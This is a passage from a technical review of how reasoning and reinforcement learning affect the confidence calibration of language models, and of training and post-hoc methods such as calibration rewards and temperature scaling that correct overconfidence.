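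Solutions in which the entropy fell at every step were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. On the full GSM8K test the figures were 93.2% and 81.7%, and on 500 harder competition problems they were 63.7% and 30.4%. Uncertainty during the reasoning thus contains information that is mostly missing from the final answer token, although recovering it this way took about 25 short completions per problem.

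### Confidence stated after reasoning

Confidence stated as a number or a phrase also comes after the reasoning, but it is an estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the results are more mixed. Michael and colleagues found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. On estimates of how long people live, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models were better calibrated, but they also differed from the chat models in many other ways, and several of them may have been trained on the life tables that the questions were based on.

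*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) varied the amount of reasoning within the same models. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, ECE rose with more reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is 0, so ECE equals average confidence, and the rise means that models became more confident in their wrong answers. It does not show whether they also became more confident in their right answers, which would be an improvement. Moving from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model.

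More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), accuracy on statements from United Nations climate reports was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, and fell to about 35.7% with 768 tokens. With the largest budget, over 24,000 tokens, it only returned to 41.7%.

Welch and colleagues included a measure between the two kinds, in which they asked each model whether its answer was correct and read the probability of "yes". In the reasoning condition, the model also reasoned about its confidence before responding. ECE for this measure fell in 10 of the 16 combinations and rose in 6. There was no general inflation, so a chain of thought does not make every later token probability too high. The probability of "yes" depends on what the model wrote about correctness in its reasoning, whereas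 the probability of "B" mostly depends on whether the model had already chosen B there.

### How much ranking ability survives in text-only models

There is clear evidence that reasoning usually makes vision-language models more overconfident and their answer probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Lowering all the probabilities would correct the overconfidence but leave most of the ranking problem. The evidence on ranking is less direct for text-only models, because most studies that measure it lack a matching run with direct answers.

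Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, tested six set-ups of reasoning models from the Qwen, Phi and Ministral families on five sets of mathematics problems. They computed the probability of the model's original answer given its finished reasoning, and fitted a simple classifier to predict correctness from it. The average AUROC was 0.756, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. When they had the model state its answer again after the same reasoning, the probability of the new answer gave an AUROC of 0.726. Agreement among eight complete solutions was a clearly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.878.

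When the model answered from the question alone, without reasoning, the resulting signals predicted whether its reasoned answer was right with an AUROC of 0.734. The reasoned answer's probability, measured after the reasoning, predicted this about as well. The immediate answer had one advantage, because its score appears to include both its probability and whether it matched the reasoned answer.

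These experiments also limit the conditioning argument. If a finished chain always determined the answer, the fresh answer would match the original in close to 100% of cases. It matched in 87.6% of cases when the original was right, but in only 24.7% when it was wrong. Some mismatches may come from chains that ran out of space or from answers that the matching rules missed. Still, many wrong chains apparently do not determine the answer, which would explain why the final probability keeps some of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones in mathematics.

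Averaging over the whole chain does not help. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the mean logprob of all tokens had an AUROC of 0.672. Most tokens in a solution are routine words and symbols with probabilities near 1, so the average barely reflects the few steps where the solution could go wrong. Recording how the probabilities change from the start of the chain to the end raised the AUROC to 0.789. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) likewise found that, in mathematics and logic, how uncertainty changes along a chain strongly predicts whether the answer is right.

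A single number that summarizes a chain's uncertainty can even be lower when the chain contains errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the highest token entropy in a chain had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting errors in several instruction-tuned models, which is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.308 in a Qwen3 4B model that reasons at length, which means that chains with errors tended to have a lower maximum entropy than chains without them.

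Whole-chain averages are also badly calibrated. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.424 for the mean token probability across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE was 0.453 on a set where the model was right 76% of the time and 0.447 on one where it was right 13% of the time. If the mean probability were 0.95 on all the questions, ECE would be about 0.19 on the first set and 0.82 on the second. The near-equal values suggest that the researchers scored equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, in which case a mean probability of 0.95 would give an ECE of 0.45 on any set. The result still shows that the average barely differs between right and wrong solutions, but the reported ECE is not what a user would see on ordinary questions.

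An earlier method multiplies the probabilities of only the tokens in the chain that the answer depends on most. *Probability is Not Enough* replaced each selected token's probability with the same constant, so the product depended only on the number of tokens. In Qwen2.5 models, this generally lowered the ECE further. Apparently, the number of tokens was the useful signal, and their actual probabilities added nothing to calibration.

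## Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a solution if its final answer is correct. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound solution, and the reward is the same whether the answer token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

### One step of RLVR

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of solutions, usually between 4 and 32. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each solution by comparing its reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

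$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose six of eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The update raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the update.

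The formula does not depend on the model's confidence, and the update raises the probability of every token in a correct solution, including the answer token. As in the derivation for preference training, maximising this kind of reward drives probabilities towards 1 even where a calibrated model would assign lower ones. In that derivation, a penalty for moving away from the original model limited the effect, but many developers leave this penalty out.

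### RLVR and SFT on the same 500 examples

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at AWS AI Labs, 2026) is the most direct comparison of RLVR with SFT. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper calls the starting models "base" models, but they had already been post-trained as assistants.

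The researchers trained on 500 CommonsenseQA questions for the first task and also tested on OpenBookQA. For the second, they trained on 500 prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, which the model had to label "Safe" or "Unsafe", and also tested on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. SFT made 5 passes through the data, and RLVR made 20 with 32 solutions per question. Confidence was the probability of the answer token (the "decision token" in the paper). Each cell below gives the result before training, after SFT and after RLVR.

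| Test set and model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5 / 68.6 / 73.7 | 0.299 / 0.074 / 0.244 | 92% / 23% / 93% |
| CommonsenseQA, 4B | 77.0 / 79.1 / 81.8 | 0.210 / 0.088 / 0.170 | 91% / 42% / 94% |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 80.5 / 81.3 / 83.8 | 0.168 / 0.060 / 0.148 | 86% / 32% / 91% |
| OpenBookQA, 1.7B | 78.8 / 79.2 / 86.2 | 0.190 / 0.046 / 0.115 | 89% / 22% / 83% |
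| OpenBookQA, 4B | 88.4 / 89.8 / 92.8 | 0.107 / 0.048 / 0.067 | 92% / 47% / 93% |
| OpenBookQA, 8B | 91.6 / 91.8 / 94.4 | 0.072 / 0.043 / 0.049 | 86% / 52% / 87% |
| Moderation, 1.7B | 82.2 / 83.7 / 87.8 | 0.162 / 0.035 / 0.122 | 91% / 22% / 100% |
| Moderation, 4B | 74.1 / 87.5 / 89.0 | 0.243 / 0.053 / 0.110 | 94% / 42% / 100% |
| Moderation, 8B | 81.8 / 88.1 / 88.8 | 0.173 / 0.039 / 0.107 | 95% / 33% / 95% |
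| XSTest, 1.7B | 74.9 / 76.0 / 79.8 | 0.230 / 0.119 / 0.202 | 91% / 50% / 100% |
| XSTest, 4B | 80.9 / 86.2 / 87.8 | 0.182 / 0.083 / 0.122 | 95% / 60% / 100% |
| XSTest, 8B | 83.6 / 86.8 / 86.2 | 0.155 / 0.068 / 0.135 | 94% / 52% / 98% |

RLVR lowered the ECE in all twelve rows, but nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy, as the last column shows. The models gave every answer nearly full confidence both before and after RLVR. SFT reduced the overconfidence itself, including on the two test sets it had not trained on, but its accuracy was about 3 points lower than RLVR's on average. The accuracies for both methods may be slightly too high because Yaldiz and colleagues used the test set to pick each model's best checkpoint.

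However, the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The RLVR models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models answered immediately because the datasets contained no reasoning and SFT used only the labels. Some of SFT's advantage may therefore come from dropping the chain of thought, since a chain of thought fixes the answer before the model reaches the answer token. The paper has no control for this, such as SFT on complete solutions.

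Other results suggest that SFT itself produced much of the improvement in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B was very overconfident even when it answered immediately, and Xie and colleagues greatly lowered its ECE with SFT on other tasks.

RLVR had a less consistent effect on discrimination. For the 1.7B model, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.57 on the moderation data and from 0.69 to 0.56 on XSTest. For the 8B model, it rose on both, from 0.72 to 0.77 and from 0.66 to 0.76. Small differences between the probabilities can help identify errors even when nearly all of them are close to 1.

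### Why the answer token stays near 1

RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model already writes. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore sampled 64 solutions per training question at temperature 1 to check whether the models, before RLVR, ever wrote solutions with moderate confidence in the answer. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. RLVR thus had hardly any moderately confident solutions to reinforce, and a reward of 0 or 1 would not have favoured them over equally accurate solutions with extreme confidence.

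Their second experiment tested what determines the answer token. They took a question the model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer implied by the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability close to 1 again. If the token's probability had reflected whether the reasoning fit the question, it should have dropped sharply.

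A penalty for moving away from the original model hardly helps here, because it keeps the model close to a starting point that was already overconfident. Adding one to the training of the 1.7B model lowered its ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231. Yaldiz and colleagues expect RLVR to make an initially calibrated model overconfident too, but they did not test this.

### Confidence during training

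In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues reported a clear increase in confidence after training Qwen3 8B on mathematics with RLVR, with the model's separate thinking mode switched off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of the confidences fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The size of this increase is uncertain because the paper's numbers conflict. The paper reports the increase, from 0.88 to 0.98, for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For that test, its results table lists an accuracy of 27.5% before training and an ECE of 0.461 for confidence from token probabilities. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.74 before training and, by the same calculation, at most 0.80 afterwards. The reported figures must therefore come from other problems or from another way of computing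 confidence.

The table does support a smaller increase in overconfidence. Across five sets of competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.263. But the ECE as a share of the error rate rose on all five sets, and from 61% to 67% overall. The average AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence with a proof that the optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. A model that divides its probability among several correct solutions is also optimal, because it earns the same reward. Both models give the correct answer a total probability of 1, which is perfectly calibrated on a question they always get right. A model becomes overconfident when it carries this certainty over to questions it still gets wrong, much as it does after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

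RLVR also leaves a model nearly certain of its answers when training starts from a true base model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, and the error rate was 0.37. When the training was on mathematics instead, the figures were 0.26 and 0.27. The paper does not give the same measurement before training, so it does not show how much RLVR changed the model's confidence.

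### Adjusting the answer token directly

Yaldiz and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the answer token's probability itself. They exclude this token from the RLVR update and train it with a separate log loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen answer if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. With $K$ options, the target for the chosen answer therefore never falls below $1/K$, which is meant to stop the answer token from contradicting the reasoning.

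On CommonsenseQA with the 1.7B model, this lowered the ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 and left accuracy at 73.7%. The ECE was lower than with plain RLVR in all twelve combinations of model and test set, and lower than with SFT in three of them. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +2.5 points. AUROC improved in all six combinations where Yaldiz and colleagues measured it. The largest improvement was from 0.57 to 0.78, for the 1.7B model on the moderation data.

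The targets are still too high for full calibration. If the model is right with frequency $a$ on a group of questions that it cannot tell apart, the average target for its chosen answer is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With two options and an accuracy of 60%, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, which exceeds the accuracy by 0.2. This gap is smaller with more options, but the models did not reach the optimum. A loss five times as strong lowered the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096.

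Another method, CCGSPG, changes the RLVR update according to the probability of the model's own text. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on the five mathematics sets, it lowered the average ECE from 0.263 to 0.231 and raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.815, but accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.6%.

### A reward for honest confidence

Most other remedies leave the answer token alone and train a separate confidence. In the method by Damani and colleagues, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a number $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

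$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is therefore highest when $q = p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 with a stated confidence of 0.6, but only 0.21 with 0.99. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

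Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the log loss replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of at most −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 gets about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate that a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With the Brier score at double weight, this happens below 50%.

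They found this behaviour in experiments with Qwen2.5 3B. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 62.7% on the easy questions and 21.0% on the hard ones. With the log reward, these fell to 20.2% and 2.0%, and some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the RLCR reward, they were 63.2% and 20.3%. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Rewarding correctness alone generally left the models the most overconfident.

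RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 after plain RLVR and 0.03 after RLCR, with accuracies of 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR, with accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7%. The models trained on HotpotQA gained less on unfamiliar questions. Across six other datasets, their average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR.

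Changing the reward improved calibration more than instructing the model to reflect. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. But a separate classifier, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, reached 0.07 without any change to the reinforcement learning. The RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. On mathematics they did worse, with an AUROC of 0.52 against 0.67.

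Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded its stated probability with a log score. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same.

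To see why, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of the model's guesses are 0.7 and half are 0.9. A guess of 0.9 scores 0.13 above the group's average when the event happens and 0.55 below it when it doesn't. The average difference is −0.08, so training correctly makes the guess of 0.9 less common. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two differences to +1 and −1, and their average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training then favours the higher guess only because the event happens more often than not. Tan and colleagues left out the division, and so does the training in *CALIBER*.

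### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR sums the two parts of its reward, so the calibration term also affects the reasoning tokens. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict in an overconfident model, because updates that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence. Their method, DCPO, computes one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the reasoning and answer. It computes another from the stated confidence and applies it only to the tokens that state the confidence.

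The confidence target combines the solution's own correctness with the share of correct solutions in its group. On the five mathematics sets, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR had an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.139. Plain RLVR reached 60.4% accuracy when it only had to answer, and 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372 when it also had to state a confidence. On three programming tests, DCPO matched plain RLVR's accuracy of about 51% and lowered the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

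DCPO scores the confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's solutions are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right solution and 0.35 for a wrong one. The expected distance is smallest at the median target, so the model scores best by stating a confidence of 0.85, which is higher than the true 0.70. With a squared distance, the best confidence would be the mean target, 0.70.

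*CALIBER* has the model state its confidence twice, which keeps the two targets separate. The confidence stated before the reasoning is trained on the group's success rate, and the one stated after the answer is trained on whether that answer is correct. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this lowered the ECE by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method, and accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest.

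RLCR can also train a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* because RLVR tends to make a model repeat one dominant answer even when others are plausible. In their tests with Qwen3 8B, the first answer in the list was correct less often than a single RLCR answer on medical diagnoses (43% against 55%) but more often on programming tasks (48% against 27%).

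### Reading the confidence from two reserved tokens

A model samples its stated confidence as text, which limits how well that confidence can be trained. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models trained with plain RLVR, RLCR or DCPO stated only a few confidence values, so right and wrong answers often had the same confidence. Random sampling also adds error. A model that outputs 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half has an expected squared error 0.04 higher than one that always outputs 0.7.

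Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence. After the answer and a short analysis of its uncertainty, the model computes the logits of both tokens, $z_H$ and $z_L$, and the confidence is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_L}}$$

This is the probability of a token other than the answer token. It is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can directly reduce its squared distance from the target instead of using that distance as a reward for sampled text. The target is again a mixture of the solution's correctness and the group's success rate. CREDO also gives more weight to solutions whose outcome differs from the confidence, such as wrong solutions with high confidence.

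The table shows results from one training run of each method on Qwen3 8B, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems. The last two rows are variants that Fan and colleagues built to find the source of the improvement.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR | stated number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | stated number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
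| DCPO | stated number | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO | two reserved tokens | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| CREDO, trained through the reward only | two reserved tokens | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Plain RLVR with an added classifier | classifier output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

DCPO had a higher ECE than RLCR here, and also in the average of three runs (0.217 against 0.159), although Ma and colleagues had found DCPO slightly better calibrated. They used somewhat different training and test sets, so the two methods' ranking may depend on the data.

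Training the reserved tokens directly was essential, since training them only through the reward gave an ECE of 0.262. But the added classifier came close to CREDO's calibration without affecting the reinforcement learning. CREDO's advantage over the classifier was clearer in accuracy, and much of that accuracy gain came from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weight, CREDO's accuracy was 72.1%.

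The finer scale also helps when a model may decline to answer. Over three runs, CREDO had an average of 372 possible confidence thresholds on the mathematics problems, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. When each model answered only the half of the problems where it was most confident, CREDO got 98.6% right, DCPO 95.8%, RLCR 95.2% and plain RLVR 92.7%.

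## Correcting the probabilities after the fact

Label smoothing, calibration rewards and similar remedies require training the model. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can instead convert each one into a more accurate probability without changing the model's weights. The conversion needs evidence of how often the model is right, usually a set of graded answers.

### Fitting a temperature

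Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ with the lowest average log loss on $N$ labelled answers that the model did not train on:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{i,k}/T)}$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of option $k$ on question $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct option. The search is for only one number, so it takes a fraction of a second.

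Suppose a model always gives its two options logits of 4 and 0. Its confidence is 0.982, but it is right on only 80% of the labelled questions. The log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, which requires a logit difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The fitted temperature is therefore 4/1.386 = 2.89, which lowers the log loss from 0.818 to 0.500 nats.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps a question's options in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. With two options, the order of confidences across questions and the AUROC also stay the same, but with more options that order can change. Suppose one question has logits 2, 0, −10 and −10, and another has 4, 0, 0 and 0. At $T=1$ the model is less confident on the first (0.88 against 0.95), but at $T=2$ it is slightly more confident on the first (0.73 against 0.71).

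More flexible corrections can do worse. For one of Guo and colleagues' 100-class image classifiers, a single temperature lowered ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Using a full matrix of weights instead raised ECE to 0.255, because the matrix had enough parameters to overfit the labelled set.

### Scaling-binning

Temperature scaling produces a continuous range of confidences, so measuring its remaining error requires bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recalibrated an image classifier with a similar method. Its error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. (They used the root mean square of the gaps instead of the plain average in ECE.)

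An alternative, scaling-binning, outputs only a few distinct confidences. It divides the labelled data into three parts. It uses the first to fit a smooth function, such as an S-shaped curve with a slope and an intercept, that turns raw confidences into better ones. It uses the second to set the edges of the bins so that each bin receives the same number of answers. It then averages the function's values for the third part's answers in each bin, and outputs that average for every new answer that falls in the bin.

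For example, if the function's values for 100 answers in a bin lie between 0.72 and 0.80 and average 0.76, every later answer in the bin gets a confidence of 0.76. An older method, histogram binning, instead outputs the share of correct answers in the bin. If the true share is 0.76, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 0.043. The average of the function's values has a standard error of at most 0.004 because the values lie so close together. The function also has some error, but it is fitted to the labels from all the bins. Scaling-binning therefore needs fewer labelled answers than histogram binning.

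With unlimited data, binning the function's outputs cannot raise the calibration error. But it gives all answers in the same bin the same confidence, which can lower AUROC.

### Errors that one temperature cannot correct

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every top answer, and one below 1 raises it, so temperature scaling does not help when a model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. In the earlier example of label bias, the model was 93% accurate on both labels but 98% confident in "Positive" and 77% confident in "Negative". The temperature with the lowest log loss is 1.02, which leaves the ECE at 0.11, whereas contextual calibration could remove the error.

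Different prompts can also need different temperatures. If a model is right 85% of the time with either of two prompts, but its confidence is 0.95 with one and 0.70 with the other, the temperatures that correct its confidence are 1.70 and 0.49.

Probabilities near 1 after a chain of thought are also hard to correct. Dividing the logits by 8 turns confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99999 into 0.76 and 0.81. This corrects the overall level and widens the tiny difference between them, but the difference is useful only if the answer with higher confidence is more likely to be right. If it isn't, as was nearly the case for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista, temperature scaling can at best give all answers roughly the same, lower confidence. An interface that rounds logprobs to three decimal places would erase the difference.

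### Recalibrating Llama 2 with examples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the Llama 2 7B base model with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They fitted each method in three ways: once on prompts without examples, separately for each number of examples, and separately for each fixed prompt. The table lists the ECE with one example for the three ways of fitting, in that order. In the RTE task, the model judges whether one text implies another.

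| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.223 | 0.216 / 0.197 / 0.176 | 0.062 / 0.007 / 0.004 |
| CB | 0.316 | 0.252 / 0.357 / 0.217 | 0.130 / 0.109 / 0.088 |
| RTE | 0.110 | 0.112 / 0.115 / 0.082 | 0.083 / 0.084 / 0.086 |
| AGNews | 0.057 | 0.087 / 0.074 / 0.074 | 0.013 / 0.009 / 0.019 |

Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely helped on SST-2 and made calibration worse on AGNews, regardless of how they fitted the temperature. Scaling-binning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in every case shown. They write that it brought the ECE below 0.1, but several results for CB and RTE are still above that.

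The ECE of 0.007 on SST-2 may be less impressive than it looks, because scaling-binning may have given nearly every answer the same confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some measured calibration error on a finite test set. If it is right on 80% of the 1,821 sentences in the standard SST-2 test set, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.017 when its confidences spread evenly over five bins, and about 0.007 when they all fall in one. An AUROC or Brier score would show whether the corrected confidences still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the recalibration results include only ECE.

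### A temperature from the prompt's own examples

Dhar and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each prompt, using only the labelled examples already in it. Like surprise calibration, their method uses the model's label probabilities at each example, so a prompt with ten examples provides ten predictions with known answers for fitting the temperature.

The table gives the average ECE first with random examples, then with examples chosen for their similarity to the question. The averages cover four tasks for Gemini and eight for the other models. The last column is for the paper's own method, CalibFormer.

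| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 / 0.183 | 0.091 / 0.084 | 0.072 / 0.061 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 / 0.180 | 0.076 / 0.070 | 0.055 / 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 / 0.102 | 0.082 / 0.080 | 0.045 / 0.040 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 / 0.083 | 0.073 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.049 |

The choice of examples mattered much less after a correction than before it, while the number of examples mattered more. Adding examples improved all the corrections, because each example is also another labelled prediction.

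The fitted temperature did not improve every result. With random examples, it worsened the average Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all the labels, from 0.308 to 0.321 for Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.246 to 0.261 for Gemini. This is probably because a few examples give a very noisy estimate of the temperature.

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions with a constant confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and a temperature is fitted to the five examples in each prompt by minimising log loss. The model has a 33% chance of predicting all five correctly, in which case the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches 0, and the fitted confidence is almost exactly 1. The fitted confidence is 0.80 with four correct predictions, 0.60 with three, and about 0.50 with two or fewer. Over many prompts, the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.12, but the two-outcome Brier score rises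 from 0.183 to 0.186 because it penalises the occasional large errors more heavily.

A bias correction related to contextual calibration made results worse for Phi-4-mini with random examples, raising the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278 and lowering accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. The correction predicts the label of each example from the other examples and treats the average prediction as the model's bias towards each label. Dhar and colleagues suggest that such corrections can do harm when the examples are not representative. On a task with 60 possible labels, most of which a short prompt leaves out, ECE rose from 0.212 to 0.289.

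Averaging the predictions over five random orders of the examples was safer. It lowered Phi-4-mini's ECE to 0.214 and raised its accuracy to 59.8%, but it requires running the model five times per question.

### Why temperature scaling helped in only one study

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error much more for Dhar and colleagues than for Zhang and colleagues, but the remaining errors were similar. In Zhang and colleagues' results, using a temperature for each fixed prompt lowered Llama 2 7B's ECE from 0.130 to 0.101, averaged over the four tasks and all numbers of examples. (These averages are calculated from the individual results because some of the averages Zhang and colleagues printed do not match them.) In Dhar and colleagues' results, Phi-4-mini's ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.091. The main difference is that Phi-4-mini started with much more error that a temperature could remove.

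This is consistent with the difference between the models. Instruction-tuned models such as Phi-4-mini tend to be overconfident on most questions, and a single temperature can correct that overconfidence. Label bias can make a base model such as Llama 2 7B overconfident on one label and underconfident on another.

Fitting the temperature separately for each prompt can't explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues also tried that. The two studies also used different tasks and different measures (smoothed ECE for Dhar and colleagues, ten bins for Zhang and colleagues). A direct test would run both methods on a base model and its instruction-tuned version with the same prompts.

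The studies also used different amounts of labelled data. Zhang and colleagues fitted their corrections on the tasks' training sets, while Dhar and colleagues had only the examples in each prompt. Ten examples in a prompt are far too few for scaling-binning with ten bins.

### A calibrator trained on other models and tasks

CalibFormer, a small transformer with 0.6 million parameters, reduces the noise by learning from many other prompts. Dhar and colleagues trained it on the predictions of three language models on ten classification datasets, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks.

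For each example in the prompt, CalibFormer receives the language model's two highest label probabilities, along with whether the model predicted the previous example's label correctly, the probability it gave that correct label, and the squared error of that probability. CalibFormer estimates the probability that the model's answer to the new question is right. Because it is trained on many prompts, it can learn that five correct predictions in a row do not justify a confidence of 1. With random examples, it lowered the average Brier score to 0.298 for Qwen3.5 9B and to 0.223 for Gemini.

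It can still worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. With similar examples, it raised Qwen3.5 9B's ECE from 0.043 to 0.063 on counterfactual statements and from 0.044 to 0.056 on medical questions. Dhar and colleagues consider it a safe default because users rarely know in advance whether a model is calibrated on their task.

Most of CalibFormer's benefit does not depend on its transformer. CalibFormer had an average ECE of 0.054 over three models, compared with 0.057 for a logistic regression on a summary of the same inputs. With Gemini, both methods need an extra call for each example because the interface returns no logprobs for the prompt. Both also need a fixed set of labels, so they do not apply directly to open-ended answers.

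### One temperature after RLHF or fine-tuning

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained model seemed poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. The earlier derivation for RLHF suggests why this can work. With two answers and a penalty strength of 0.1, training turns an original confidence $p$ into a new one, $q$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{0.1}$$

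The added term makes the log-odds between 4.6 and 5.9 times as large when $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.9. One temperature therefore nearly reverses the change:

| Original confidence and accuracy | Confidence after training | After dividing the logits by 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.87 |

The match is not exact, even in this idealised case.

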